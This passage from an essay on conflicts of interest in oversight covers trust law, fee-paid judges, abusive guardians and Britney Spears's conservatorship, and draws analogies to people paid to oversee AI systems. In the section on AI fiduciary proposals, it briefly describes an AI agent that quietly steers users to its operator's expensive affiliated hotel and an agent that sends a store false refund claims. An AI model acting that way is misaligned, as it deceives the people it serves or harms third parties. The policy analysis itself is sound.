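A beneficiary who is a child, unborn or mentally incapacitated cannot give valid consent, so the law allows substitutes. Parents can sometimes consent for minor and unborn children. Otherwise, a careful trustee asks the court for approval, and a guardian ad litem (a representative appointed for that case) or another representative speaks for the beneficiary. Charitable trusts have no definite beneficiaries, so usually only the state's attorney general can enforce them. A trustee who gets the attorney general's approval for a conflicted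 deal is safe in practice.

The substitute may have a conflict too. Under a model American law on health care, a spouse or close relative can decide whether to end an incapacitated patient's life support. That relative is often an heir, who inherits less the longer the treatment lasts. Langbein describes three safeguards. People can name someone else while they are still well, although this doesn't help anyone who has never been able to choose. A dissatisfied relative can go to court, and doctors can refuse an instruction that breaches accepted standards.

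No company could collect informed consent from everyone its AI system might harm, so the nearest model for representing the public is the attorney general. An AI system would be even harder to represent. Its consent would prove little because its developer can train it to agree, and anyone appointed as its trustee would need an outsider to approve the fee.

### Should a fair deal be allowed?

Langbein proposed making the presumption against conflicted transactions rebuttable, so that a trustee could defend one by proving that she had acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. Melanie Leslie replied in *In Defense of the No Further Inquiry Rule* (2005) that beneficiaries still need the strict rule because other checks on trustees are weak. Their disagreement depends on several premises, and the evidence for each is mostly anecdotal.

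Langbein begins by arguing that many conflicts do no harm and some help. He rejects as "simply wrong" a leading treatise's claim that nobody can act fairly for himself and a beneficiary in the same transaction. Dentists, for example, diagnose the cavities they are paid to fill. Some dentists abuse this position, as do some other businesses. In 1992, investigators found evidence that staff at Sears car-repair shops were selling unneeded repairs. But if diagnosis were separated from treatment, everyone would need a second appointment, so the law tolerates the conflict and punishes the abuses.

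Langbein also describes courts applying the strict rule against trustees who had helped the estate. In an Illinois case, Will of Gleeson, a landowner died 15 days before planting season. Her trustee, who had farmed the land as her tenant for two years, renewed the lease to himself because a new tenant might have been hard to find. The court accepted that he had acted honestly but made him hand over his profit from the crop. A New York executor guaranteed the estate a minimum price for a property while he looked for a better offer. He bought the property only because of that guarantee, but had to give it back. Langbein concludes that such rulings encourage trustees to let a beneficiary lose money rather than take a risk on her behalf.

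These cases show that the rule sometimes punishes the wrong person. They cannot show how often, because trustees it deterred from cheating never appear in a law report. Nobody can count the good deals that trustees were afraid to make, either. Langbein himself would keep a complete ban where incentives are perverse and abuse is hard to detect, as when an athlete bets on his own team. An overseer who earns a share of an AI system's revenue is in a similar position if nobody else can tell how much risk she saw.

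The second premise is that courts can now find out the truth. When the strict rule took shape, witnesses in the English Court of Chancery gave written answers to questions drafted in advance, and nobody could cross-examine them. A lawsuit could outlast the people who had brought it. Langbein calls the rule "Bleak House law", after Charles Dickens's novel about the court. Judges can now order a trustee to produce documents and answer questions under oath. Trustees must also keep accounts and tell beneficiaries about important matters without being asked. Langbein concedes that these records will not reveal every irregularity and that amateur trustees keep worse records.

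Better evidence helps only if someone looks for it, and Leslie's objection is strongest on this point. Langbein expects the lawyers who draft trusts to notice which banks treat beneficiaries well and to steer clients away from the others. Leslie (2005), in a separate article on trustees' duties, was less optimistic about monitoring. According to Langbein, she feared that lawyers would curry favour with a bank in the hope of future business. Such a lawyer would have much the same incentive as an auditor who depends on the company she audits.

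Langbein replies that beneficiaries find it just as hard to catch a careless trustee, yet courts hear a careless trustee's defence. He would also make a trustee pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs if the trustee could prudently have asked a judge first but did not. That would help someone who suspects a bad deal and hesitates to sue, but not someone who never finds out about it.

Langbein's third argument comes from company law, which once had the same strict rule and dropped it. A director may now do business with her own company if she discloses her interest, directors without a stake approve the deal, and the terms are fair. But most American trusts have a single trustee, so there are no disinterested colleagues to approve the deal. A shareholder can also sell her shares, while a beneficiary usually can neither sell her interest nor dismiss the trustee without cause. Langbein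 acknowledges these differences but still finds the comparison instructive. The differences weaken the comparison most for beneficiaries who have nobody watching the trustee on their behalf.

Both sides can cite the rule on advance approval in their favor. Langbein thinks it shows that the beneficiary's best interest was always the real test. A defender of the strict rule can answer that the strict rule already lets honest trustees make good deals if they ask before they profit. Asking takes money and time, and the trustee in Gleeson had only 15 days. But a judge can refuse the request before anyone is hurt, and the trustee has to reveal the conflict to get permission. Langbein's rule looks adequate for a beneficiary who can read the accounts and sue, but the case for the strict rule is better when the protected party can do neither.

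Judge Andrews made a similar distinction in his dissent in Meinhard v Salmon. He thought courts should look at the facts when one business partner accuses another, but he accepted that good faith and lack of injury made no difference for trustees, executors and guardians.

### Officials who lived on fines and fees

Judges have also been strict about their own profession. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), the US Supreme Court considered a village mayor who tried people for breaking Prohibition laws. He received court costs on top of his salary, but only when he convicted. He fined Ed Tumey $100 and received $12 in costs. The Court held that this system denied defendants due process because it could tempt an average judge not to hold "the balance nice, clear and true". It reversed the conviction without asking whether the mayor had given in to the temptation, even though the evidence of guilt was strong.

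Ward v. Monroeville (1972) went further. The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, kept none of the fines he imposed, but they supplied more than a third of the village's revenue, and about half in 1964. The Court held that his responsibility for the village's finances was enough of a temptation to disqualify him. Clarence Ward, a driver fined for two traffic offences, could have had a fresh trial before another judge, but the Court held that he was entitled to a neutral judge the first time. The reasoning would apply to a safety manager on a fixed salary who also answers for her company's revenue. In Dugan v. Ohio, a year after Tumey, the Court had allowed a salaried mayor to impose fines, but he was only one of five members of the city commission and had little to do with the city's finances.

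These mayors had a reason to punish too often, whereas an overseer with a share of an AI system's earnings has a reason to stop it too rarely. Nicholas Parrillo's history *Against the Profit Motive* (2013) describes both tendencies in American government before salaries became normal. Some officials earned bounties for doing things people didn't want. Customs officers took a share of the penalties they obtained from importers until 1874, and federal prosecutors earned fees for convictions until 1896. Other officials charged fees for services people did want, such as naturalisation, which gave them a reason to be generous to applicants. In Parrillo's account, legislators replaced both with salaries because they came to see that bounties made citizens distrust the law and fees for services made officials too accommodating.

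The direction of the bias therefore depends on which decision earns money. If a company paid its AI reviewers for every system they halted, it would replace the revenue share's incentive to be lenient with an incentive to halt systems, like the Ohio mayor's incentive to convict.

### Proposals to make AI companies fiduciaries

Since 2025, companies have released AI agents that shop, book travel and manage accounts for consumers, and several lawyers want those companies to owe users a duty of loyalty. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes an agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its operator and never mentions cheaper, better-reviewed ones. The user sees a completed booking and has no reason to complain. The brief argues that disclosure cannot solve this, because users do not see the options an agent rejected and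 may lack the time or skill to judge them.

The proposal covers both the company that trains the underlying model and the company that offers the agent to consumers. These companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees, and stop it from steering users towards their own products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only within the task the user had delegated, and would start in fields such as finance and health care.

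*AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (Marks, 2026) starts from Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain's similar proposal, made more than a decade ago, to treat digital platforms as "information fiduciaries". Marks thinks this never took hold because users do not delegate decisions to a platform or depend on it as they would on an adviser. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages that dependence. He would bar these companies from taking kickbacks or exploiting users' emotional reliance, and would not let them waive these duties through standard terms of service. This limit on waivers fits the older law on consent, since few users know what they are agreeing to.

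The two proposals differ on who should act. Marks believes that courts can impose these duties now, based on how a system is marketed, designed and used. Genasci Smith and colleagues expect courts to hesitate because agency law requires a principal to control the agent's actions, so they ask Congress to legislate. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would prohibit agents from benefiting their providers to the detriment of users. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that private lawsuits would be enough, since most users would never notice a breach and would have lost little money. They want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

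All of these duties are owed to users. An agent that sends a store false refund claims may serve the shopper well, and its duty of loyalty to her does not protect the store. Nor do duties to users protect people who have never used a dangerous model but could be injured by it. In an earlier draft, *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, Boine (2023) also counted as beneficiaries people on whom a company uses an AI system without their knowledge, and wanted AI systems to serve society at large. That would bring back the problem of divided duties, because what is best for a user is not always best for everyone else.

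The AI system is not a beneficiary in any of these proposals. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss its legal status only to explain that the duty must fall on companies because software is not a legal person and has no assets from which to pay damages.

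## Guardians paid from a ward's estate

American courts appoint guardians for adults who can no longer manage their own affairs, often because of dementia. Guardians are fiduciaries, and their fees usually come out of the money they have to protect. *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough estimate of 1.3 million cases, based on reports from selected states.

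### From petition to final account

A case begins when someone, typically a worried relative, petitions a court to declare an adult incapacitated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, described the usual steps in *Guardianships* (2004). The court notifies the person and holds a hearing. In nearly all states she may attend and have a lawyer, and most states require clear and convincing evidence of incapacity. The judge can appoint a relative, a friend, a lawyer, a paid professional or an agency to control her money, personal life or both. Some states call a guardian of property a conservator. She typically loses the right to vote, marry, sign contracts, sell her house or decide on her medical treatment.

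Once appointed, the guardian sends the court periodic reports on the ward's finances and wellbeing. A professional guardian normally also asks the judge to approve her fees, which she then takes from the ward's savings and income. A ward who recovers, for example from a stroke, cannot dismiss the guardian and must ask the court to end the arrangement.

A paid guardian can gain at each stage of a guardianship. An appointment gives her a new source of income. If she charges by the hour, she earns more from every bank visit and court motion, whether or not the ward needed it. She also chooses which carers, lawyers and estate agents to hire with the ward's money, and may favour her friends or her own company. Her fees continue for as long as the guardianship does, so until the money runs out she has a reason not to tell the judge that the ward has recovered. *When the Guardian is An Abuser* (Pogach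 and Wood, 2019) lists as a warning sign a guardian who drains an estate and then asks to resign.

Guardianship differs from client-paid oversight because the ward pays the guardian but a judge chooses her. A professional guardian who wants more cases therefore has to satisfy judges, who may have little time to examine her work. Her pay usually comes from the ward's savings, benefits or legal settlement rather than from new earnings, though the singer Britney Spears kept performing under her conservatorship.

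### GAO's 20 cases

For *Guardianships* (2010), GAO selected 20 cases from the previous 15 years that had ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of liability. The cases came from 15 states and the District of Columbia. The guardians had stolen or otherwise improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 victims. One guardian, an accountant, took about $2 million of that from a 101-year-old woman in Colorado. He moved half of it to his company, which bought a handball club.

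GAO found that courts did not properly screen guardians in 6 of the 20 cases or oversee them in 12. In 11, courts and federal agencies did not communicate properly about abusive guardians. In one case, a Missouri court let a taxi driver who had been convicted of armed robbery manage the affairs of an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease. The driver embezzled more than $640,000, and county workers found the man in the driver's basement, dehydrated and wearing a nappy.

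The oversight failures often involved guardians who held several roles. A Kansas social worker was one woman's guardian, therapist and landlord, and received her federal benefits on her behalf, so he could pay himself from her estate without anyone else examining the bill. In another case, a Colorado conservator went three years without reporting his fees to the court. When the family complained, court examiners said they had neither the time nor the knowledge to deal with it.

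A North Carolina guardian misappropriated $332,730 over 14 years, and poor communication allowed him to continue after one agency had noticed a problem. The Department of Veterans Affairs stopped sending him his ward's benefits when he failed to file accounts two years in a row, but it never told the local court, and it resumed the payments once he filed.

GAO warned that its results do not describe guardians in general. It chose cases in which somebody had already proved abuse, and favoured those involving professional guardians or large losses. Courts failed to supervise the guardian in 60% of these cases, but they may have neglected the accounts of honest guardians just as often. The 20 cases suggest how abuse can continue, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much less abuse there would have been with better oversight.

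Nobody knows how common such abuse is. GAO also collected hundreds of allegations from 45 states and the District of Columbia but could not determine whether abuse was widespread, and GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) reached the same conclusion six years later. When Teaster and colleagues surveyed state court administrators, respondents from at least 14 states said they could readily count their guardianships, but none of the state experts said they could collect figures on confirmed abuse. Some of those interviewed said that most of the possible frauds they investigated involved family guardians, so professional fees are only part of the problem.

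### When the fee is the means

Most of the guardians in GAO's cases took money they had no right to. Others have done so through their fees, which are harder to challenge because a guardian is allowed to charge for her work.

April Parks ran a guardianship business near Las Vegas and often had between 50 and 100 wards at a time. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Questions surround professional guardian who left Nevada* (2016), lawyers for the county's public guardian found that she had billed several hours, at $170 an hour, for tasks such as opening wards' mail. At that rate, two hours a month for each of 50 wards would bring in $17,000 a month. The lawyers also found that she repeatedly billed twice for the same service on the same day, and that she left only a few hundred dollars in each account, whatever the size of the estate. She charged 90-year-old Inessa Sanborn more than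 $11,000 in fees but, the lawyers said, would not replace the shoes Sanborn was holding together with tape.

In 2017, prosecutors charged Parks and two associates on 270 counts. The indictment alleged that more than 150 people had lost over $550,000, partly through overbilling for court filings and bank visits (Associated Press, 2017). A judge later sentenced Parks to 16 to 40 years in prison and ordered almost $560,000 in restitution, according to the Las Vegas Sun. One of her wards, Bill Mesloh, who is blind, told the sentencing hearing that Parks first visited him in a rehabilitation centre after surgery. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* reports that he then spent six months cut off from his wife.

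One of GAO's 20 cases shows how a guardian can create paid work for herself. A certified professional guardian in Washington state hid an elderly man's will from his family and the court. She then earned $20,000 in legal fees by repeatedly filing motions that went against his written wishes. She received a disciplinary letter for this and another for not visiting a ward for eight months. When GAO published its findings, she was still the guardian of 86 people.

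Guardianship has also been imposed on people who were not ill. In the early 1920s, oil royalties made the Osage of Oklahoma some of the richest people in the world. Federal law limited many Osage people's control over their own money, largely on the basis of ancestry, and county courts appointed guardians for them, often local white lawyers and businessmen. The guardians collected fees, and some sold their wards goods at inflated prices. The wards' wealth made the appointments valuable, which gave local people a reason to want the system to continue.

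### Recent inquiries in New York and Florida

New York law bars guardians from providing health care to their own wards for profit unless the court finds that nobody else is available. In August 2024, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Yvonne Murphy, one of the state's busiest guardians, had repeatedly hired her own company, Beacon Eldercare. Over three years, wards accounted for $1.5 million of Beacon's revenue, about a quarter of the total.

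Martin Chorost, a ward with dementia, had more than $800,000. Murphy paid Beacon $417,697 of it before he died in 2019, and took tens of thousands of dollars in guardianship fees. In 2015, a court examiner responsible for checking her reports warned the judge that her two roles could conflict. The judge ordered a review, which found the care "appropriate and beneficial". But the reviewer was not asked whether Murphy could fairly decide how much care to buy from herself. ProPublica found no record that the judge addressed that question either, and he later appointed her to 11 more guardianships.

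In July 2024, another judge barred Murphy from serving as a guardian because of her dealings with a wealthy ward's property. Murphy had helped a business associate buy four townhouses from the estate of the ward's husband for about $3 million, and he resold them within months for nearly $8 million. The judge noted that the associate also lent Murphy $200,000, which he said she never repaid. Murphy denied wrongdoing in court filings. The decision came almost five years after the examiner reported her concerns in 2019.

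New York Guardianship Services, a company that looked after people without family or friends, charged one elderly woman $450 a month. She lived with rats, bedbugs and no heating while the company told the court her home was "appropriate". After ProPublica reported on her case, a judge ordered the company to repay $5,400, a year's fees, for a period when it had provided "minimal services, if any". By January 2025, ProPublica reported, the state attorney general was investigating about half a dozen guardianship organisations. New York City had 157 examiners for 17,411 wards, about 111 each, and their reviews could take years.

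In the same month, Florida's state auditors criticised the agency that supervises professional guardians. According to the Miami Herald's *Florida’s elderly guardians operate with little oversight, ‘shocking’ state audit finds*, the agency's only routine check on 566 guardians was an optional questionnaire they filled in about themselves. Staff did not verify or analyse the answers. A deputy auditor general compared this to students "grading their own tests". The agency received 174 complaints in about a year and a half. Its public website showed only 7 of the 28 complaints it had upheld against the guardians it disciplined.

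Inspectors in Miami-Dade County found that people connected with a public guardian's office had gained from selling wards' homes. In 2015, an investment company bought one ward's house for $125,000 and sold it weeks later for $149,000 to the girlfriend of the office's property coordinator, who had helped manage the first sale. An honest fee schedule would not have prevented this, because the gain came from a sale.

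### What each kind of fee rewards

Suppose a ward has $200,000 and needs 60 hours of a guardian's time a year. The figures below are invented. The middle columns show what the guardian earns if she works too little, the right amount or too much.

| Fee | 20 hours | 60 hours | 100 hours | If she spends $50,000 more on the ward's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an hour | $2,000 | $6,000 | $10,000 | No change while money remains |
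| 3% of the estate a year | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | Her fee falls by $1,500 a year |
| $450 a month | $5,400 | $5,400 | $5,400 | No change while money remains |
| $100 an hour, up to $5,000 a year | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | No change while money remains |

The hourly fee pays the guardian $4,000 for 40 hours of unnecessary work. It also gives her a reason to visit the ward and deal with problems, which the percentage and monthly fees do not. The percentage fee discourages her from spending money on the ward, but it rewards her for protecting the estate from thieves and bad investments.

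A guardian paid a flat monthly fee per ward earns $90 an hour if she does the work properly and $270 an hour if she does a third of it. The easiest way to increase her income is to take on more wards and spend less time on each. A company that paid its AI overseers a flat sum for each system they watched would create the same incentive.

A cap limits how much the guardian can gain from padding her hours. But in this example she works unpaid after the 50th hour, so a ward whose health suddenly worsens may get less attention when the ward needs more. A fixed cap also does little to protect a ward with a small estate, since a $5,000 fee is 2.5% of $200,000 but half of $10,000.

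Most courts could not test these predictions about incentives from their own records. Teaster and colleagues found that courts could most often compile the type of case and whether guardians had filed their reports on time. Data on complaints, removals and prosecutions were largely inaccessible, and much of the detail was available only in individual case files. A researcher would probably have to read those files to learn whether wards do better under hourly or percentage fees.

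### Screening and bonds

Evidence on safeguards is also scarce. In *Incapacitated Adults*, Brown (2011) told a Senate subcommittee on GAO's behalf that courts with little money might hesitate to adopt new methods of monitoring guardians without evidence that the methods worked. GAO asked the federal government to consider paying for pilot projects to test them.

GAO tested how states screen guardians by inventing two applicants, one with bad credit and one using a dead person's Social Security number, and seeking certification for them in Illinois, Nevada, New York and North Carolina. They obtained certification, or met the requirements for it, in all four states. Nobody checked the applicants' credit or whether the Social Security number was valid. But GAO had deliberately chosen states that required neither fingerprint checks nor lengthy training, so the other nine states with certification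 programmes might have screened applicants better.

More states have since introduced checks. Brown counted 13 that required an independent criminal background check, and Pogach and Wood counted about 20 that required a criminal check, a credit check or both. These counts don't measure whether wards are safer in those states. Screening could have stopped the Missouri taxi driver, and credit checks might identify people whose debts make stealing more tempting. But GAO found a screening failure in only 6 of its 20 cases, and a background check can't predict what someone will do once she controls an estate.

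A bond is an insurer's guarantee to compensate the estate if the guardian misuses its money. In one of GAO's cases, a lawyer in Washington, DC, failed to notice her secretary embezzling from two wards and neglected to collect rent for one of them. A court ordered $97,000 in restitution, and bond companies paid all but $27,000. Victims who had to rely on the guardian for repayment often recovered far less. The Colorado accountant had repaid $4,366 of more than $2.5 million when GAO checked, and the Missouri taxi driver had repaid nothing.

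These cases suggest that bonds can compensate for financial harm, but not that they prevent it. Bonds also help only if a court requires them. The North Carolina State Auditor found that one court clerk's office had failed to assess and collect bonds to protect wards.

### Court approval of fees

A judge who must approve each fee can refuse a padded bill if she can see what the guardian did. In GAO's 2004 survey, most of the California and Florida courts that replied required guardians to submit records of their time and expenses when requesting payment, but some in both states did not.

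The approval rule also helped one of Parks's wards, Norman Weinstock. Because Parks had paid herself without permission, a judge could order her to return $22,000 to him without first deciding whether the charges were fraudulent. Parks then filed for bankruptcy, which paused all efforts to recover the money.

A Long Island judge may have achieved more by requiring disclosure. In 2015, Murphy asked Judge Gary Knobel to approve $20,656 for six weeks of care that Beacon had provided to a blind 19-year-old. He approved it but ordered her to disclose, in any future request, what she personally earned from Beacon's services. According to ProPublica, payments to Beacon then stopped. In Queens, where another judge imposed no such condition, they continued for years. This is only one case, and the young woman's needs might have changed. Still, disclosure probably worked better here than it would for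 an ordinary consumer, because the judge could refuse to approve payment.

### Professional audits in Minnesota

In 2005, a county court in Minnesota discovered that a professional conservator was exploiting her clients. It removed her, but she carried on in other counties because the courts had no reliable way to warn one another. The state moved all conservators' accounts onto one computer system and, in 2012, began building a central team of auditors. In 2016 the team had ten auditors, three of them part-time, according to *Written Testimony to the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* by Boyko, who managed the team. Conservators had reported $908 million in assets the year before.

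An auditor compares a conservator's accounts with bank statements, cheques, receipts and tax returns, and checks whether the spending suits the ward. An average audit takes eight hours, and a complicated one takes more than 40. The audit team audited every first annual account above $3,000 so that new conservators learned early what auditors expected. It also audited accounts before their periodic court hearings, and any account that worried local staff. The auditors work for the courts, so conservators cannot choose a lenient one.

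In the first ten months of 2016, 17% of audits found no problems, 48% found minor errors, and 23% found several accounting problems but no sign of loss or misuse. The remaining 12% raised concerns about losses, loans, unapproved or unsuitable spending, or conservators mixing the ward's money with their own. Auditors found charges for nail salons and women's clothes in the accounts of an elderly man in a nursing home. They also found excessive fees, relatives billing at professional rates for repairs they were not qualified to do, and invoices forged by conservators.

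The 12% is not an estimate of how many conservators steal, because some serious findings might reflect ignorance of the rules, and accounts that someone had already found suspicious were more likely to be audited. But the programme clearly finds problems. The Minnesota Judicial Branch, which put the share with serious concerns at nearly 14%, reports that audit letters have frequently prompted repayment. When an audit documents a loss, judges most often remove the conservator and order repayment, according to *The need for court reform*.

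These figures cannot show whether theft has become rarer in Minnesota without comparable figures from before the audits began, when the state did not know how much money conservators controlled. Financial audits can also miss other kinds of harm. The Star Tribune reviewed more than 100 cases with the most serious audit rating, along with some other contentious ones, and concluded that a clean audit does not always mean a case is going smoothly. Similarly, an auditor might use an AI system's logs to check whether its overseer reported faults and charged fairly, but could not tell from the overseer's invoices whether she had made good decisions.

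### Investigations by a Florida court clerk

Florida requires court clerks to audit guardians' reports, and the clerk in Palm Beach County has an inspector general who investigates suspicious ones. The county has about 3,000 open guardianships, with assets estimated at more than $1 billion. Audits in Minnesota take eight hours on average. At that rate, auditing every Palm Beach guardianship once a year would take about 13 people working full time. The inspector general and his team of three also investigate the clerk's own office.

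According to the Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller's *Annual Report* (2026), the office's guardianship hotline received 80 calls and messages in the year to September 2025, and 42 of them needed further work. The office identified $515,305 in questionable or unverifiable spending and misreported assets, bringing the three-year total to $1.76 million. These figures count money that investigators questioned, not money returned to wards. The amount identified varies widely from year to year. In the year to September 2024, the office carried out 392 basic reviews of guardianship reports, compared with 34 the following year, but its guardianship audits identified no financial losses or questionable sums.

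The inspector general's staff consider deterrence the programme's greatest benefit, but offer no measurement of it. A guardian who knows that someone may check her bank statements probably has more reason to be careful. To show a deterrent effect, the county would have to compare guardians who expected an audit with similar guardians who did not. The office also had an agreement, which ended in July 2024, to investigate complaints about professional guardians for the state agency that auditors later criticised.

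### Caseload limits and periodic review

Limiting how many wards a guardian may have would counter the incentive to take on more people than she can look after. If the Washington guardian with 86 wards had worked alone for 1,800 hours a year, she could have given each about 21 hours. The case for a limit rests on this kind of arithmetic and on examples such as Parks, not on measured results. States would also need to know how many wards each guardian has. Florida has lacked this information, according to the Palm Beach inspector general's office. OPPAGA, the state legislature's research office, reports that the legislature has now ordered a statewide database.

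A limit on the number of wards would also reduce some guardians' income. At $5,400 a ward, a guardian with 86 wards collects about $464,000 a year, and one with 40 collects $216,000. A guardian who has staff to pay may then need to charge each ward more or stop taking cases.

Periodic review would require a judge to ask at intervals whether the ward still needs a guardian. At present, the ward often has to raise the question, even though the guardian may control the money needed to hire a lawyer. Weinstock had been under Parks's control for six years, and she had a financial reason not to find out whether he still needed a guardian. Parks began resigning from her cases in December 2015, and by the following May a court had found Weinstock competent and restored his personal rights, though he might have recovered only recently.

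GAO has recommended such reviews, according to the trade magazine Financial Advisor, but its recommendation does not show that they free people who no longer need a guardian. A review based only on the guardian's own report would probably achieve little. One New Hampshire court sent volunteers, mostly retired people, to visit wards at least once a year and report back. The volunteers had no fees to lose if a guardianship ended. GAO studied this court because guardianship organisations considered it exemplary, not because of evidence that its wards were better off.

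### Would lower fees drive good guardians away?

Guardians sometimes argue that stricter rules or lower pay will leave wards with nobody to help them. Murphy's lawyer told the court that punishing her would have "a chilling effect" on people's willingness to serve. When Parks gave up her cases, she blamed a new licensing law, claiming it would make her business too hard to sustain. Both had an obvious interest in making this argument. Parks's departure probably helped her wards, and the county's public guardian took over 39 of them.

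The shortage is real, however. ProPublica reported in early 2026 that about 30,000 New Yorkers need a guardian and that there are too few guardians to serve them. People with no money for fees and no relatives willing to serve are the most likely to go without. Project Guardianship, a New York organisation that campaigns for more public funding, estimates that at least 1,500 people in the state lack the guardian they need. Fees therefore appear to affect whether a poor person gets a professional guardian. There is much less reason to think that higher fees attract more honest guardians, since Parks and Murphy both made a good living from their wards.

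A shortage of guardians also weakens other safeguards, because a judge who cannot find a replacement may tolerate a guardian with a conflict of interest. About a decade ago, New York's attorney general found that a nonprofit called Integral Guardianship Services had improperly lent its senior officials hundreds of thousands of dollars. Integral repaid the loans and agreed to reforms, but it closed a few years later, leaving hundreds of wards without a guardian. Some of its former employees started new guardianship businesses, several of which were among those under investigation in 2025.

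Public funding could pay for guardians without drawing on wards' estates. A bill before New York's legislature in early 2026 would give $15 million a year to nonprofit guardians for people who have no money and no one to help them. These guardians would have less to gain from overcharging wards, although they would still depend on whoever awarded the funding.

Staff of publicly funded guardians could also still steal from wards. In another of GAO's cases, two employees of a publicly funded guardian's office in California took $97,000 from wards who had nobody else to look after them. One learned the method from the other, a permanent employee who also took kickbacks from a worker she hired to clean wards' homes.

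## Managers paid from what the people in their charge earn

Most guardians draw their fees from a ward's savings. A few supervisors have instead drawn their income from the earnings of someone who was still working, taking either a percentage or nearly everything. They earned more when that person worked more, much as an overseer would if she were paid from an AI system's revenue.

### Britney Spears's conservatorship

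In February 2008, Judge Reva Goetz of Los Angeles placed the singer Britney Spears, then 26, under a conservatorship. Spears had recently been through two involuntary psychiatric holds. Goetz gave Spears's father, James, control over her daily life and, with a co-conservator, over her money. Goetz also ruled that the singer was incapable of hiring a lawyer, and appointed Samuel Ingham to represent her. Within a year, she had appeared on national television, released a number-one album and prepared for a tour of almost 100 shows.

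By 2021 Britney Spears's father received about $16,000 a month as her conservator, plus $2,000 for office rent, according to *Britney Spears quietly pushed for years to end conservatorship*, a New York Times report in the Las Vegas Sun drawn from confidential court records. The court also let him take a 2.95% commission on her 2011 tour and 1.5% of the gross revenue from performances and merchandise at her Las Vegas residency.

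The residency reportedly earned $138 million from nearly 250 shows, or roughly $550,000 a show, so his share of each was about $8,300. He earned more from two shows than from a month's salary. In a year with 50 shows, he would have earned about $414,000 from the residency and $192,000 in salary, and a year off for his daughter would have cost him two-thirds of that income. If the court had paid him 1% a year of her fortune, about $60 million by 2021, he would have earned roughly the same total and lost very little when she rested.

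Estimates of James Spears's total income vary. According to Business Insider's *Here's all of the main people who've been paid by Britney Spears' financial estate*, her later lawyer, Mathew Rosengart, said James Spears earned at least $2.1 million from the residency and $500,000 from the tour. Together, that is about as much as his salary over thirteen years, which would come to about $2.5 million. *Britney Jean Spears's Opposition to James P. Spears's Motion to Compel Deposition* (Rosengart, Bertzyk and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of at least $6.3 million, based on accounting records.

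### Did his share make her work more?

Britney Spears's lawyers argued in a court filing quoted by REDEF that the arrangement "incentivized him to maximize Ms. Spears's output". In a June 2021 statement to the court, which Mossburg transcribed in *Read the full transcript of Britney Spears' court hearing statement*, Spears said her management had warned that it could sue her if she refused a 2018 tour. She also said that her therapist put her on lithium a few days after she turned down a new Las Vegas show. In 2014, Ingham had told the court that she had talked of retiring but believed the conservatorship prevented it.

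Lawyers for Britney Spears's father said he acted out of love and that his management had rescued her. Yahoo Entertainment's *Britney Spears conservatorship* reports their claim that her fortune grew from $2.8 million to more than $60 million under his control. That is evidence that the conservatorship preserved her money, although she had earned much of it on stage. It also means that by the later years she did not need the income from another tour.

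None of this proves that the percentages changed her schedule. Her managers also profited when she performed, and a conservator on a fixed salary might have accepted the same bookings. By late 2024, three years after the conservatorship ended, she had made little new music beyond a 2022 collaboration with Elton John and had vowed never to return to the industry. This fits her account of having worked against her will, but 13 years of conflict could also have put her off performing.

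Britney Spears stopped performing in early 2019, when she cancelled a second Las Vegas residency. That December, according to Rosengart, Rowen and colleagues (2021), in *Ex Parte Application for an Order to Advance September 29 Hearing Date*, her father approved a minimum payment of $500,000 to her business managers, Tri Star, about $300,000 more than it was supposedly due. A guaranteed minimum gives a manager less reason to push a client back on stage, but Spears was the one who paid for it. A lawyer for Tri Star said that it had "faithfully served the estate".

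### Why the court let it continue

The court had approved the father's percentages. Under California's court rules, conservators must avoid conflicts of interest and even the appearance of them. In a 2026 case note, *In The Matter of Brenna Nichol Clark*, the Ventura County Superior Court objected that a conservator had hired her spouse as her lawyer at the estate's expense. A conservator's commission on a ward's concerts looks at least as self-serving. W. Michael Hensley, a probate lawyer not involved in the Spears case, told the New York Times that the father's two roles were "fraught with conflict".

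Spears complained about the arrangement long before the public heard of it. At a closed hearing in 2014, Ingham passed on Spears's belief that her father was drinking. Her father's lawyer called a request for more random alcohol tests inappropriate, and the judge agreed, asking, "who is she to be demanding that of anybody?" Two years later, Spears told a court investigator that she did the work while everyone around her was on her payroll, and that she wanted the conservatorship to end as soon as possible.

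A court investigator recommended keeping Britney Spears's conservatorship because of her complex finances, susceptibility to undue influence and intermittent drug problems, but asked for a path to independence. Her ability to perform did not show that she could look after herself, since a successful performer can still be easy to cheat. But her finances were complex partly because she kept working, so her success became a reason to keep her under control.

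Spears's own lawyer, Ingham, also had a conflict of interest, because his appointment depended on the conservatorship. He charged her estate $521,070 for the 17 months to February 2021, about $30,700 a month, nearly twice her father's salary. He raised her complaints in 2014, and in 2020 he asked the court to suspend her father. Yet Spears said in June 2021 that she had not known she could petition to end the conservatorship, as Dalton reported in *Britney Spears' court-appointed attorney resigns*. Earlier that year, her father's lawyer had cited the lack of a petition as though it showed her consent.

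Spears also paid for the lawyers who opposed her. Legal bills reached at least $2.7 million in the first 11 months, according to ABA Journal's *Britney Spears Legal Bills Top $2.7M Under Dad's Conservatorship*. One of her father's law firms later billed $893,751 for about four and a half months in which it fought her attempt to remove him. By mid-2021, the same firm had charged $541,065 for "Media Matters", according to *Supplemental Petition for Suspension and Removal* (Rosengart, Rowen and colleagues, 2021). The firm said this work protected her privacy.

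### How the conservatorship ended

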